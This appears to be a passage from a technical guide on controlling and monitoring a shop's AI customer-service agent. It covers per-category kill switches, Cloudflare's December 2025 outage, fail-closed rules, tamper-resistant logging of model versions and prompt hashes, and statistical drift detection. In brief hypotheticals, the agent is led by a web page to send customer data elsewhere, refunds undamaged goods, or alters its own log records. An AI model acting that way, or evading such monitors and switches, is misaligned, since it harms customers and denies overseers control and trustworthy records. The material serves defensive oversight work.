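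CrowdStrike's switch also stops a whole agent, so the shop couldn't use it to stop refunds alone. Straiker's rival product is closer to a category switch. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that it can suspend an agent or withdraw its access to particular tools and data.

### Repairing what the agent has already done

In September 2026, Okta, CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services and nine other companies formed the Blueprint Alliance to agree on how to secure agents. Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance to Advance a Shared Architecture* (2026) lists "instant and reversible" containment among the group's principles. Staff can later lift a reversible restriction, but this does not undo what the agent did before it was contained. *AI agent security goes beyond access* (Wilson, 2026) lists a way to deal with completed actions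 as a separate requirement, alongside visibility and limited permissions.

Staff usually can't undo these actions, so they have to make up for them with new ones, which engineers call compensation. For a wrong email, they might send a correction. For a wrong refund, the shop can cancel the payment if the money hasn't moved, void a store-credit code if the customer hasn't spent it, or ask for the money back. If the agent has sent customer data to an outside site, the shop can ask the site to delete it and tell the customers affected, but it can't be sure that no copy remains.

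This work needs its own written procedure because it requires human judgement. About 70 of the 690 emails were probably fine, and an apology for a correct message would confuse the customer, so someone has to review the list. At two minutes per email, that takes 23 hours of staff time, compared with three and a half hours for the 100 emails in the fast case.

Staff should cancel pending refunds as soon as they have switched refunds off, because more of them go through every hour. Staff must also be able to send the corrections while the agent's email is still off, from an account that the switch doesn't block. The agent should not write the corrections until someone has found the fault.

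### A kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used a kill switch on a minor internal tool, which broke websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic it handles. The outage lasted about 25 minutes.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that the trouble began when it tried to protect customers from a serious, newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Engineers wanted the firewall to examine more of each incoming request, so they began to raise the amount it holds in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this change gradually. During the release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers, so they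 turned it off, using a different system that sends new settings to every server within seconds.

The firewall works through lists of rules. A typical rule blocks a request, logs it or skips some checks, but a rule of type "execute" makes the server run a second list of rules. The testing tool relied on an "execute" rule. Cloudflare had used its kill switch on misbehaving rules several times, and the engineers followed a written procedure, but they had never used the switch on an "execute" rule.

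The switch itself worked. The servers skipped the rule and did not run the second list. Then another piece of code tried to file the results from that list. Because of a bug that had been there for years, this code could not handle an "execute" rule without results, and it crashed. On sites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of firewall rules, nearly every request returned an error.

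Cloudflare's timeline can be split in the same way as the shop's stopping delay:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:47 | The change reaches the network | |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident | 3 |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change | 21 |
| 09:12 | The reversal reaches every server | 1 |

Detection and propagation together took four minutes. The other 21 minutes passed between the alert and the reversal, although Cloudflare says engineers identified the problem shortly after making the change.

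The shop's harness could easily contain a bug of this kind. Suppose it copies the payment company's reference number into the order record after each refund call. A refused refund has no reference number, so the harness might crash and end the customer's session. Switching off refunds would then end every conversation in which the model requested one, although a category switch is meant to keep those conversations going.

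Cloudflare points out that some programming languages rule out this type of error, and that its newer software, written in one of them (Rust), handled the change correctly. But using Rust does not prevent every failure to handle an error. Cloudflare acknowledged in its May 2026 follow-up that the code that failed in a longer outage on 18 November was in Rust and also lacked a way to handle an error. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a software reliability blog, strongly favours kill switches but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can cause unforeseen failures.

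### Instant or gradual?

Cloudflare releases new software in stages, first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, and the release system reverses the change if errors rise. In December 2025, changes to settings skipped these stages, and one such change caused an outage. Cloudflare (2026) now releases settings changes the same way as software in most cases, including changes to the kind of setting that caused the outage. When it announced this plan, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

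Cloudflare did not need to turn off the testing tool quickly on 5 December, because the tool was doing no harm. Turning it off gradually over the day would probably have revealed the bug while it affected only a few sites.

An emergency is different, because the fault continues wherever the switch has yet to arrive. Suppose the shop switched email off in 1% of sessions, then 10%, 50% and finally all of them, waiting five minutes at each step. During the tenfold fault, the rollout alone would let about 500 more emails through:

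$$41.7 \times 5 \times (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) \approx 500$$

Switching a category off in an emergency should take effect everywhere at once. Switching it back on can be gradual, starting with 1% of sessions, so that if the fault is still there, the agent will send about 0.4 emails a minute instead of 42. Changes to the code that reads the switch can also go out gradually, as can any use of the switch for routine maintenance. The shop would then seldom use the fast route, so a bug in it could go unnoticed for years, as Cloudflare's did.

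### When the harness cannot read the switch

The harness also needs a rule for when the store that holds the category states doesn't respond. A control fails open if actions are allowed when it can't be reached, and fails closed if they are refused. After the December outage, Cloudflare chose to make much of its network fail open. If a server can't read a new settings file, it now uses the last good one where possible. Otherwise, it may let visitors through without some of the usual checks. Cloudflare decides case by case, but for a company that delivers other people's websites, reduced service is often better than none.

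For an agent, the answer depends on what a wrong action would cost and how long a right one can wait.

| Action category | If the store does not respond | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading records | Use the last known state for 15 minutes, then refuse | The agent can do little without order records, but a lookup may expose private data |
| Drafting replies | Allow (fail open) | Staff check every draft |
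| Sending email | Refuse, and save the text for staff (fail closed) | Nobody can call a message back, and most can wait an hour |
| Issuing refunds | Refuse, and save a proposal for staff (fail closed) | Money is hard to recover, and customers can wait a day |
| Browsing outside sites | Allow a fixed list of courier and manufacturer sites, and refuse the rest | Parcel tracking carries little risk, while an unknown site may receive customer data |

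Failing closed does the shop little harm. If the store is down for an hour, about 250 emails and eight refunds have to wait. If email failed open during that hour and the tenfold fault struck, the agent would send 2,500 emails and the switch couldn't stop it. The outage and the fault could have a common cause, such as a bad software release or an attacker who blocks the store on purpose.

Using the last known state is a compromise. If the server's last copy has refunds on, permission to pay should expire quickly, because staff may have switched them off since. A copy with refunds off can stay in force indefinitely. The harness also has to handle a missing answer as an ordinary event, because a crash would stop every category, including those meant to fail open.

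### Rehearsing every switch

Staff may also be unable to reach the switch. In both of its outages, Cloudflare found that its security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed, and that some internal tools had stopped working because they relied on the network that was down. On 18 November, customers who weren't already logged in or using an automated access key were also locked out of their settings, because the login page's test that a visitor is human was down.

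The shop needs a backup route to the switch that still works when its usual sign-in service or main servers are down. By the spring of 2026, Cloudflare had built backup routes into 18 important services. After some exercises in small teams, it held a drill on 7 April with more than 200 staff. The switch must also be outside the agent's own permissions, because a limit that the agent can lift will not hold when the agent goes wrong.

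Only a test of the switch on an "execute" rule would have uncovered the December bug. A drill in the general procedure would have missed it, because the engineers followed the procedure correctly. The shop therefore has to test each of its four states on each of its five categories, which makes 20 tests, plus a few for calls that belong to two categories, such as an email containing a store-credit code.

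Most of these tests can run on a copy of the system, with a fake payment company. The final tests should use the live system, because a copy may not have the same queues, tokens and stored settings. This would cause little disruption. Turning off refunds for ten minutes on an ordinary day would delay one or two refunds, and turning off email for the same time would delay about 40 messages.

Before flipping the switch, the tester should open a long chat session, queue some test emails and start a helper agent, to see whether the switch stops all of them. The tester should also confirm that customers can still look up their orders. The mail company's records will show when the last message went out. The harness's own log isn't enough, because it misses anything that bypassed the harness. The tester should also test switching email back on, since that is when the queued messages go out. The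 shop should repeat the relevant tests whenever it adds a tool or changes how the harness handles a refusal.

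## What must be logged to tie behaviour to a model version and prompt?

Suppose the shop's refunds double overnight. Staff can switch refunds off, but to find the cause they need to know which model requested each refund and what instructions it had at the time. The payment company's records contain neither. The harness has both when it handles a tool call and should log them then, because the prompt and the model may have changed by the time staff investigate.

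### One record for each tool call

The harness can write a short record whenever the model requests a tool, including when it refuses the call. For the customer with the cracked kettle lid, the record of the £40 refund might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 2026-11-09 14:32:07 UTC | When the model requested the refund |
| Session | s-48213 | The conversation it belongs to |
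| Agent | shop-service 4.12 | The agent and the release of its harness |
| Action category | Issuing refunds | The category that the harness looked up |
| Tool | `refund_card` | The tool that the model named |
| Destination domain | api.payments.example | Where the harness sent the request |
| Decision | Allowed | What the enforcement point decided |
| Decision source | Category state | What the decision rested on |
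| Result | Paid | What happened next |
| Model requested | `gpt-5.6` | The name in the shop's request |
| Model served | `gpt-5.6-sol` | The name in the provider's response |
| Prompt hash | 7c1e09 | A fingerprint of the standing instructions |
| Tool-definition hash | e93b44 | A fingerprint of the list of tools |
| Policy version | refunds-12 | The shop's rules in force at the time |

The harness refuses refunds both when staff have switched them off and when an outage prevents it from reading the switch. The decision source matters most for these refusals because the two cases can be distinguished only by their source.

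The harness should write the record before it runs the call and add the result afterwards. If the connection drops during a refund, the record will have no result, and staff will know to check with the payment company whether the refund went through.

The reasoning setting and the amount of each refund are also worth logging. A lower default reasoning setting was one of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints, and it would not have changed either hash. Without the amounts, a £40 refund and a £400 refund look the same in the log.

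### The model requested and the model served

Some model names, such as "chat-latest", are pointers that the provider can move. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI set the name `gpt-5.6` to route requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. If OpenAI later points `gpt-5.6` at something else, the shop's code and the "model requested" field will stay the same.

Pointers and fixed model names can look alike. Neither `claude-sonnet-4-5` nor `claude-sonnet-4-6` includes a date, but the first points to the latest dated version of that model and the second is fixed. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has released every updated model under a new name, and it describes the belief that undated names are always pointers as a common misconception. OpenAI's *Deprecations* adds to the confusion by calling `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` a "snapshot", a word that usually means a fixed version.

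Moving a pointer to a new model version can change an agent's behaviour. *Backward compatibility*, a section of OpenAI's developer reference, tells developers to expect such changes, and warns that the same messages could work differently with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o than with the May one. It recommends that developers use fixed versions and test their own applications. The date of a move can also be hard to predict. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, from 2025, said only that its pointers typically moved within a week of a new release.

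The "model served" field shows when the move happened. Providers usually return a model name with each response, and it can be more specific than the name requested. *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names from the open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry, gives the example of a request for `gpt-4` that `gpt-4-0613` answered. The shop's record assumes that OpenAI's response is equally specific about `gpt-5.6`, which the shop should check. Anthropic also lets developers look up which model a pointer refers to, but the name in the response is better evidence because the pointer could move between the lookup and the call.

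A served name is only the provider's label. It would probably not have revealed the routing fault of August 2025, because the misrouted requests went to the right model on the wrong servers. An identifier that also covers the infrastructure might have revealed it. Glama's *System Fingerprint*, a third-party guide to the interface of xAI's Grok models, describes a code in every response that changes whenever the model's parameters, the server settings or the infrastructure change. Where a provider returns such a code, the shop should log it. A new code doesn't show which of the three changed, though, and many infrastructure changes don't affect the answers.

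### Computing a prompt hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code. The shop should store all 64 characters, although six are enough for the examples here.

The shop's prompt is a template with gaps, which the harness fills with the date and the customer's order. If the harness hashes the finished prompt, nearly every session gets its own hash, and 10,000 different hashes a day are useless for comparing one prompt with another. Even a prompt that contains only the date gets a new hash each morning. In this example, with invented hashes, staff edit the instructions on Wednesday:

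| Day | Inserted line | Hash of the finished prompt | Hash of the template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Today is 9 November 2026. | 41f0c2 | 7c1e09 |
| Tuesday | Today is 10 November 2026. | b8d37a | 7c1e09 |
| Wednesday | Today is 11 November 2026. | 0e95f4 | d26a81 |

The hash of the finished prompt changes every day, so Wednesday's edit doesn't stand out. The hash of the template changes only on Wednesday.

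The harness therefore hashes the template before filling the gaps, and hashes the tool definitions separately:

```
function clean(text):
    text = use_one_unicode_form(text)
    text = use_one_kind_of_line_ending(text)
    return encode_as_utf8(text)

template = clean(load("service_prompt"))    # still contains {date} and {order}
tools = clean(to_json(tool_definitions, sort_keys = true))

prompt_hash = sha256(template)
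tool_definition_hash = sha256(tools)
```

The cleaning step is needed because computers can store identical-looking text in different ways. An "é" may be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and Windows marks the end of a line differently from Linux. Without this step, two of the shop's servers could report different hashes for the same prompt. The harness should also build the finished prompt from the cleaned text. Otherwise, the model could receive different prompts that were logged with the same hash.

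Tool definitions need a hash because the model reads them as part of its prompt. If someone changes a description from "refund a damaged item" to "refund an item", the system prompt stays the same, but the model may start to issue more refunds. The harness should compute this hash for every model request, since outside tool servers can change their definitions during a conversation. Sorting the keys before hashing keeps the hash the same when a server lists the same fields in a different order.

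Some inserted text also works as an instruction. If the harness copies the returns policy from the shop's website into the prompt, cutting the returns period from 60 days to 30 does not change the template's hash. The shop can hash the policy text separately or count it as part of the template. A workable rule is to hash any text that staff write and exclude text that differs by customer or by day.

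The shop cannot hash text it never sees, such as the system message that OpenAI's server adds. A new hash also doesn't show the size or effect of a change. Correcting a typo and deleting "not" from "do not refund undamaged goods" both produce an unrelated hash. Frequent small edits leave less data for comparing versions, because each new hash starts with no history.

### Keeping the text behind the hash

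Staff need the prompt template's text to find out what changed. The shop can save each version once, under its hash, so that staff can compare any two line by line.

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a store of this kind for prompts, guardrail settings and the limits on what an agent may decide. The store should control who can make changes, and changes to the live system should require a written reason and approval. AWS says a common mistake is to treat system prompts as low-risk and skip this approval. One line in a system prompt was among the causes of the Claude Code complaints, which supports AWS's view.

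AWS uses "configuration drift" to mean that the settings in use no longer match the approved ones, which is narrower than a change in behaviour. It advises companies to take regular snapshots of their development, testing and live settings, compare them, and raise an alert about any difference that no approved change explains. This can catch a temporary setting that somebody forgot to reverse, such as AWS's example of a guardrail flag changed during an incident.

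AWS also recommends automatic repair, but this could undo a kill switch. Suppose the approved state for refunds is "allowed" and staff switch refunds off in an emergency. A repair program that detects the mismatch could turn them back on. The shop should exclude the category states from automatic repair and instead remind staff each day of any category that is still off.

### What Codex records

Codex can export a log of its activity, but OpenAI leaves the export off by default. Once a company turns it on, Codex sends records of several kinds of event:

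- When a conversation starts, it records the model, the reasoning settings and the approval policy.
- For a tool decision, it records whether the call was approved and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user.
- For a tool result, it records how long the call took, whether it succeeded, and a piece of the output.

Each exported event also carries the version of the Codex client and a label for the environment, such as "staging" or "prod".

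Codex also reports network decisions. A February 2026 change to its source code by mcgrew-oai (2026) gave these events one name and four fields: scope, decision, source and reason. An operator has to read the fields together. When Codex allows a request that its basic list of sites would have refused, the decision is "allow" but the reason is "not_allowed", so an operator who counted only reasons would record the request as blocked.

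By default, Codex removes the text of the user's prompts and keeps only their length. OpenAI recommends keeping this setting unless company policy explicitly permits storing prompts. For its own staff, OpenAI keeps the text. When a security alert flags unusual activity on a developer's computer, an AI agent reads the original request, the approvals and the tool results, then passes its analysis to the security team. This investigation would be harder without the prompt text.

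The redaction does not cover everything. A tool result can contain part of a customer file, and OpenAI tells companies to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, large organisations can also export the prompts and responses, along with the user, time and model, through the Compliance API.

An operator building the shop's event record from Codex's export would have to add the action category, the policy version and the two hashes. The operator would also need to check which model was served, because OpenAI's list of typical events includes a model only for the start of a conversation.

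The operator can add the category later, on the server that collects the logs, by looking up the tool's name. The policy version is harder to add later because a Codex session may still be using old rules after an administrator changes them, so the time of an event does not prove which rules applied. The software that assembles the prompt has to supply the hashes.

### The OpenTelemetry fields

Codex exports its logs through OpenTelemetry, which lets companies collect data from different programs in one place. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* reports that Claude Code and Microsoft's VS Code Copilot can do the same. The project also publishes conventions so that every program uses the same names for data about AI models and agents.

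The conventions cover only part of what the shop needs:

| Shop's field | In Codex's list of typical events | In the OpenTelemetry conventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session | A record when a conversation starts | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Agent | Client version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Tool | Tool decisions and results | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Decision and source | Yes | None |
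| Model requested | Model, at the start | `gen_ai.request.model` |
| Model served | Not listed | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Prompt hash | Not listed | None, but fields for the prompt's name and the system instructions |
| Tool-definition hash | Not listed | None, but a field for the full definitions |
| Action category | Not listed | None |
| Policy version | Approval policy, at the start | None |

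A prompt's hash identifies it more reliably than its name, because staff can rewrite a prompt without renaming it. They can also change an agent without changing its version, unless a program updates the version automatically. The served model is also easy to leave out of the log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an earlier edition of the rules for agents, requires software to record the requested model if it is available, but only recommends recording the served model. The shop should require both fields.

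OpenTelemetry has also not settled its field names. It moved the AI conventions to a separate project in June 2026, and on 21 August the new project still had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). In an October blog post, *Day 29｜展望*, Fngi (2026) describes the conventions as still unstable and warns that if an update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name may lose part of its data without showing an error.

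If an update renamed the field for the tool, drift monitoring could wrongly show the agent's refunds falling to zero overnight. The shop can protect itself by translating every incoming field name into its own fixed set and raising an alarm when the share of records with an empty field jumps.

### Privacy and storage

By default, programs that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions record details such as model names and durations, but not prompt content or tool call arguments, because these can contain sensitive data. If the shop keeps this default, the harness has to compute the hashes before the text is discarded.

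The event record can be useful with very little customer data in it. For browsing, the harness can store only the domain, since the rest of the URL may contain an order number or a name. The log will then not show whether the agent put customer data in the URL. Storing the URL's length would partly help, since unusually long URLs are worth checking. For email, the harness can record whether the recipient matched the customer on the order, without storing the email address. Hashing the address would hide little, because anyone with a list of customers could hash every address on it and look for a match.

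Storage depends mostly on how much text the shop keeps. With four tool calls in each of its 10,000 daily sessions, the agent produces 40,000 records a day, or 20 megabytes at 500 bytes each. Full prompts take more space because the harness resends the whole conversation on every pass through the model. If a session takes five passes and the average prompt is 30 kilobytes, the prompts add up to 1.5 gigabytes a day, 75 times as much as the records. If 25 of those 30 kilobytes are the template and tool definitions, the shop can store those once under their hashes and reduce the prompts to 250 megabytes a day.

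Snowflake, a data company that sells monitoring for agents, points out that some teams save money by keeping only a sample of their logs, which leaves gaps when they need to investigate. For the shop, sampling is a bad way to save 20 megabytes. Suppose the agent contacts an unfamiliar website 20 times in a day and the shop keeps a random 1% of its records. The chance that none of the 20 survives is

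$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so the shop would probably not learn about the site that day. It should keep every event record and save money on the full text, for example by storing it only for sessions that triggered an alarm and deleting it after 30 days.

### Missing records

A log contains only the calls that the code is written to record. If a programmer adds a tool for discount codes and forgets to log its calls, refunds may seem to fall while the agent gives away as much money as before. The shop can avoid this by logging each call in the same function that checks the category's state, so that every tool call made through the harness is recorded.

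Logging the model version and prompt is easy for a company that wrote its own harness. With other companies' software, engineers have to find where to attach the logging, match each operation to a standard name, and repeat the work when the software changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial work for every new framework. The OpenTelemetry project is testing whether AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the results.

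Another option is a gateway, which can log calls without changes to each agent's code. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one that records every tool call passing through it, including the identity behind the call and whether a policy blocked it. But Wang, whose company TrueFoundry also sells a gateway, acknowledges that a gateway cannot log work the agent does locally.

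A kill switch that ends Codex abruptly could also destroy the record of its last actions, because Codex collects events in batches and sends the remainder when it closes. If a developer runs the command-line version with network access turned off, the logs cannot reach the company's server.

A more basic weakness is that the shop's harness both runs the tools and writes the log. A bug can make it record a refund as refused after paying it. If an agent can run commands on the same machine, it may be able to change or delete the records. The harness should send each record straight to a separate system, using a key that can add records but cannot edit or remove them. This protects records already sent, but the harness can still send false ones.

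To test that, the shop needs a count from someone else. Each night it can compare its log with the payment company's list of refunds made with the agent's key. If the log shows 193 paid refunds and the payment company's list shows 200, seven refunds either bypassed the harness or were logged incorrectly. The shop can check email the same way against the mail company's list of sent messages, and browsing against the proxy's list of destinations.

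## How do tool-call rates, new domains and policy violations show drift?

Once the harness logs every tool call, the shop can compare the agent's behavior before and after a change. It can track how often the agent takes each kind of action, which websites the agent contacts for the first time, and how often the agent breaks or tries to break a rule. All three signals can also change for harmless reasons.

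| Signal | How the shop computes it | Harmless change | Harmful change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-call rate | Sessions with at least one call in a category, divided by all sessions | A bad batch of kettles raises refunds | A new prompt leads the agent to refund undamaged goods |
| New domains | Sessions that contact a domain missing from the list of known ones, divided by all sessions | The shop stocks a new brand, and the agent opens its maker's site | A web page has instructed the agent to send customer data elsewhere |
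| Policy violations | Sessions with at least one attempted or completed violation, divided by all sessions | The shop tightens a rule, and ordinary requests now break it | The agent starts emailing people who are not on the order |

The most useful measures depend on the agent's job. For a customer-support agent, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking the volume of outgoing email and the number of lookups that cross from one customer's records to another's. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns against watching only response times and error rates, because subtle drift appears first in behavior such as the choice of tools. AWS gives no data for this, but it is plausible, because an agent can pay an unjustified refund quickly and without triggering an error.

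### Rates and normal variation

Raw counts rise and fall with traffic. On a sale day with 15,000 sessions, 300 refunds look like a jump from the usual 200, but the rate is still 2%. On a quiet Sunday with 5,000 sessions, 150 refunds look like a fall, although the rate has risen to 3%.

The shop should count sessions with at least one refund, because the test in the next part treats each session as a yes or a no. This count doesn't show when the agent refunds the same order five times in one session, so the shop should also track the number of refunds per session and the average refund amount.

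If each session had an independent 2% chance of a refund, the daily count would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 14. On 19 days out of 20, the count would fall between roughly 173 and 227. Real counts vary more, since one late lorry or faulty batch affects many customers at once. The shop can measure this extra variation by plotting its daily rates for a month.

Some of the variation comes from the model. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request, so the differences between runs came from the models. Tool-sequence similarity, which is 1 when two runs use the same tools in the same order, averaged 0.87. The values the models passed to the tools overlapped less, averaging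 0.69 overall and 0.52 on deliberately vague requests.

This suggests that the shop's refund rate should be steadier than the details of each refund. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the tasks did not include payments. Yagubyan also found that differences in the values did not predict failure. The shop shouldn't rely on that finding, because a £40 refund and a £400 one differ in their values.

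### Is 3% really higher than 2%?

Suppose staff edit the system prompt. The baseline has 200 sessions with a refund out of 10,000, or 2%. The first 1,500 sessions on the new hash have 45, or 3%. A two-proportion test measures how surprising this gap would be if the true rate had not changed:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sessions, and *p* is the rate in both groups together. In this example, *p* is 245 out of 11,500, or 2.13%. The gap is 1 percentage point and the denominator is 0.4 points, so *z* is about 2.5. The *p*-value is about 0.012, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.2% of the time.

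The size of the change is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. If the shop moved all its traffic to the new prompt, that could mean anywhere from 10 to 190 extra refunds a day.

The test also assumes that sessions are independent. If late lorries and faulty batches double the variance, *z* falls to about 1.8 and the *p*-value rises to about 0.08, which most statisticians would not count as evidence of a change.

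The shop can work out in advance how many sessions it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 2% to 3%, this gives about 3,800 sessions on each side. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%, it gives about 13,800, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. With a larger baseline of 10,000 old sessions, the shop needs only about 2,200 new ones to detect the rise to 3%. At full traffic, those arrive in just over five hours, but if the shop sends only 5% of its sessions to the new prompt, they take more than four days.

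### Watching twenty metrics at once

The shop probably watches more than refunds. If it tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each metric then needs a *p*-value of 0.0025 or lower, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The refund result, at 0.012, is too high to meet the new threshold.

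The test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 3% at the stricter limit, so the result does not rule out a rise under the new prompt. To raise that chance to 80%, the shop would need about 5,400 sessions on the new prompt. Meanwhile, a staff member could read the 45 refund conversations, which might settle the question in an afternoon.

Bonferroni treats a change in refunds and a change in draft replies as equally important. The shop could give its three most dangerous metrics a limit of 0.01 each and divide the remaining 0.02 among the other 17. It has to choose these limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to give the largest limit to whichever metric has just moved.

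AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three, for measures that include how often an agent calls its tools. If the shop checks 20 metrics once a day and they vary only by chance, it will get about one warning a day and one critical alert every 18 or 19 days. The critical limit has a *p*-value of 0.0027, almost the same as the Bonferroni limit for 20 metrics. Hourly checks at the same limits will produce far more false alarms.

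### Measuring the whole mix of tools

An agent can also change how it divides its work, for example by searching the web for answers it used to find in the order records. Jensen-Shannon divergence condenses the difference between two mixes into one number:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

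In this formula, *p* and *q* are the shares of tool calls that go to each category in the old and new data, and *m* is their average. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Here are the shares for 40,000 baseline calls and 6,000 calls on the new prompt:

| Action category | Baseline | New prompt | Share of the divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading records | 60% | 52% | 31% |
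| Browsing outside sites | 19.5% | 27% | 66% |
| Sending email | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Drafting replies | 5% | 5.25% | Under 1% |
| Issuing refunds | 0.5% | 0.75% | 3% |

The divergence is about 0.0066, whereas chance would produce only about 0.00014 if the calls were independent. Calls in one session depend on each other, so a fairer check is to shuffle whole sessions between the two groups a thousand times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

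Refunds have risen by half, but the last column shows that they account for only 3% of the divergence because they are rare. The measure can easily miss a shift in rare, expensive actions, so the shop needs a separate test for refunds.

The calculation must also include tools missing from the baseline. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that counts only the tools in its training data, so a run that uses only new tools produces a row of zeros.

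In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) compares tool use over successive periods using a chi-square statistic, another measure of the difference between two mixes. Rath combines it with 11 other measures into an Agent Stability Index, which signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The evidence comes entirely from 847 simulated workflows. Each workflow's baseline is its first 20 interactions. If the shop used its first 20 sessions as a baseline, there would be a 67% chance that none included a refund. A single index also makes it harder to see which behaviour has changed.

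### How the mix changes within one conversation

An agent's choice of tools also changes during a task, even when nothing is wrong. Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories* examined this in a public set of simulated customer-service cases for a retailer and an airline. Aegis is an open-source monitoring project that shares its name with Yuan and colleagues' interception system. No one has peer-reviewed the analysis, and the project promotes its own drift detector in the same post.

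The analysis compares an agent's first four tool calls in a case with its last four, using entropy, a measure of variety:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

*H* is 1.386 if the agent uses four different tools once each, and 0 if it uses the same tool four times. Aegis counted a fall in *H* of 0.3 or more as a "collapse". It could score only the 812 runs that had at least eight calls, and 39.8% of them collapsed. In retail cases, the collapse rate was 48.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28.1% for GPT-4o.

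Aegis also reports that runs either keep their variety or lose it abruptly, with little in between. Much of this pattern comes from the method, because four calls can have only five different entropy values, which makes a fall of between 0.14 and 0.34 impossible. The difference between the models may partly reflect run length, since longer runs lost more variety.

A collapse is often normal, because the agent needs fewer kinds of tool once it has found the customer and the order, as Aegis acknowledges. The post includes no test of whether collapses led to failures. The measure would also be of little use to the shop, whose sessions average four tool calls. An operator with longer sessions could track the share of sessions that collapse and compare it between prompt versions, since a lasting change in that share would be drift.

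### Adding up small shifts

A rise from 200 refunds a day to 214 is too small to stand out on any one day. Over a year, it would cost the shop about £200,000 at £40 a refund. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects small, lasting shifts by adding up the daily excess. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - \mu_0 - k)$$

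Each day, the shop takes the number of refunds *xₙ*, subtracts the expected number *μ*₀ and an allowance *k*, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit *h*.

The best allowance is 7 refunds, half the shift the shop wants to detect. For that allowance, Bourazas gives a limit of 4.389 standard deviations, which produces one false alarm every 500 days on average. One standard deviation is 14 refunds, so the limit is about 61 refunds.

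| Day | Refunds | Refunds − 207 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 205 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 196 | −11 | 0 |
| 3 | 218 | +11 | 11 |
| 4 | 209 | +2 | 13 |
| 5 | 224 | +17 | 30 |
| 6 | 203 | −4 | 26 |
| 7 | 221 | +14 | 40 |
| 8 | 226 | +19 | 59 |
| 9 | 215 | +8 | 67 (alarm) |

Every day in the table is less than two standard deviations above normal, but the total passes 61 on day 9. The total was last zero on day 2, so the best estimate for the start of the change is day 3, and staff can look for a release or edit around that date.

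For a shift of this size, CUSUM takes about nine days on average to raise an alarm. A rule that reacts only when a single day is three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 days. The single-day rule works well for large jumps, and Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both. The shop should also run a second sum to detect falls, since a drop in refunds may mean that the agent is refusing valid claims. When traffic varies, the expected number should be 2% of that day's sessions instead of a fixed 200.

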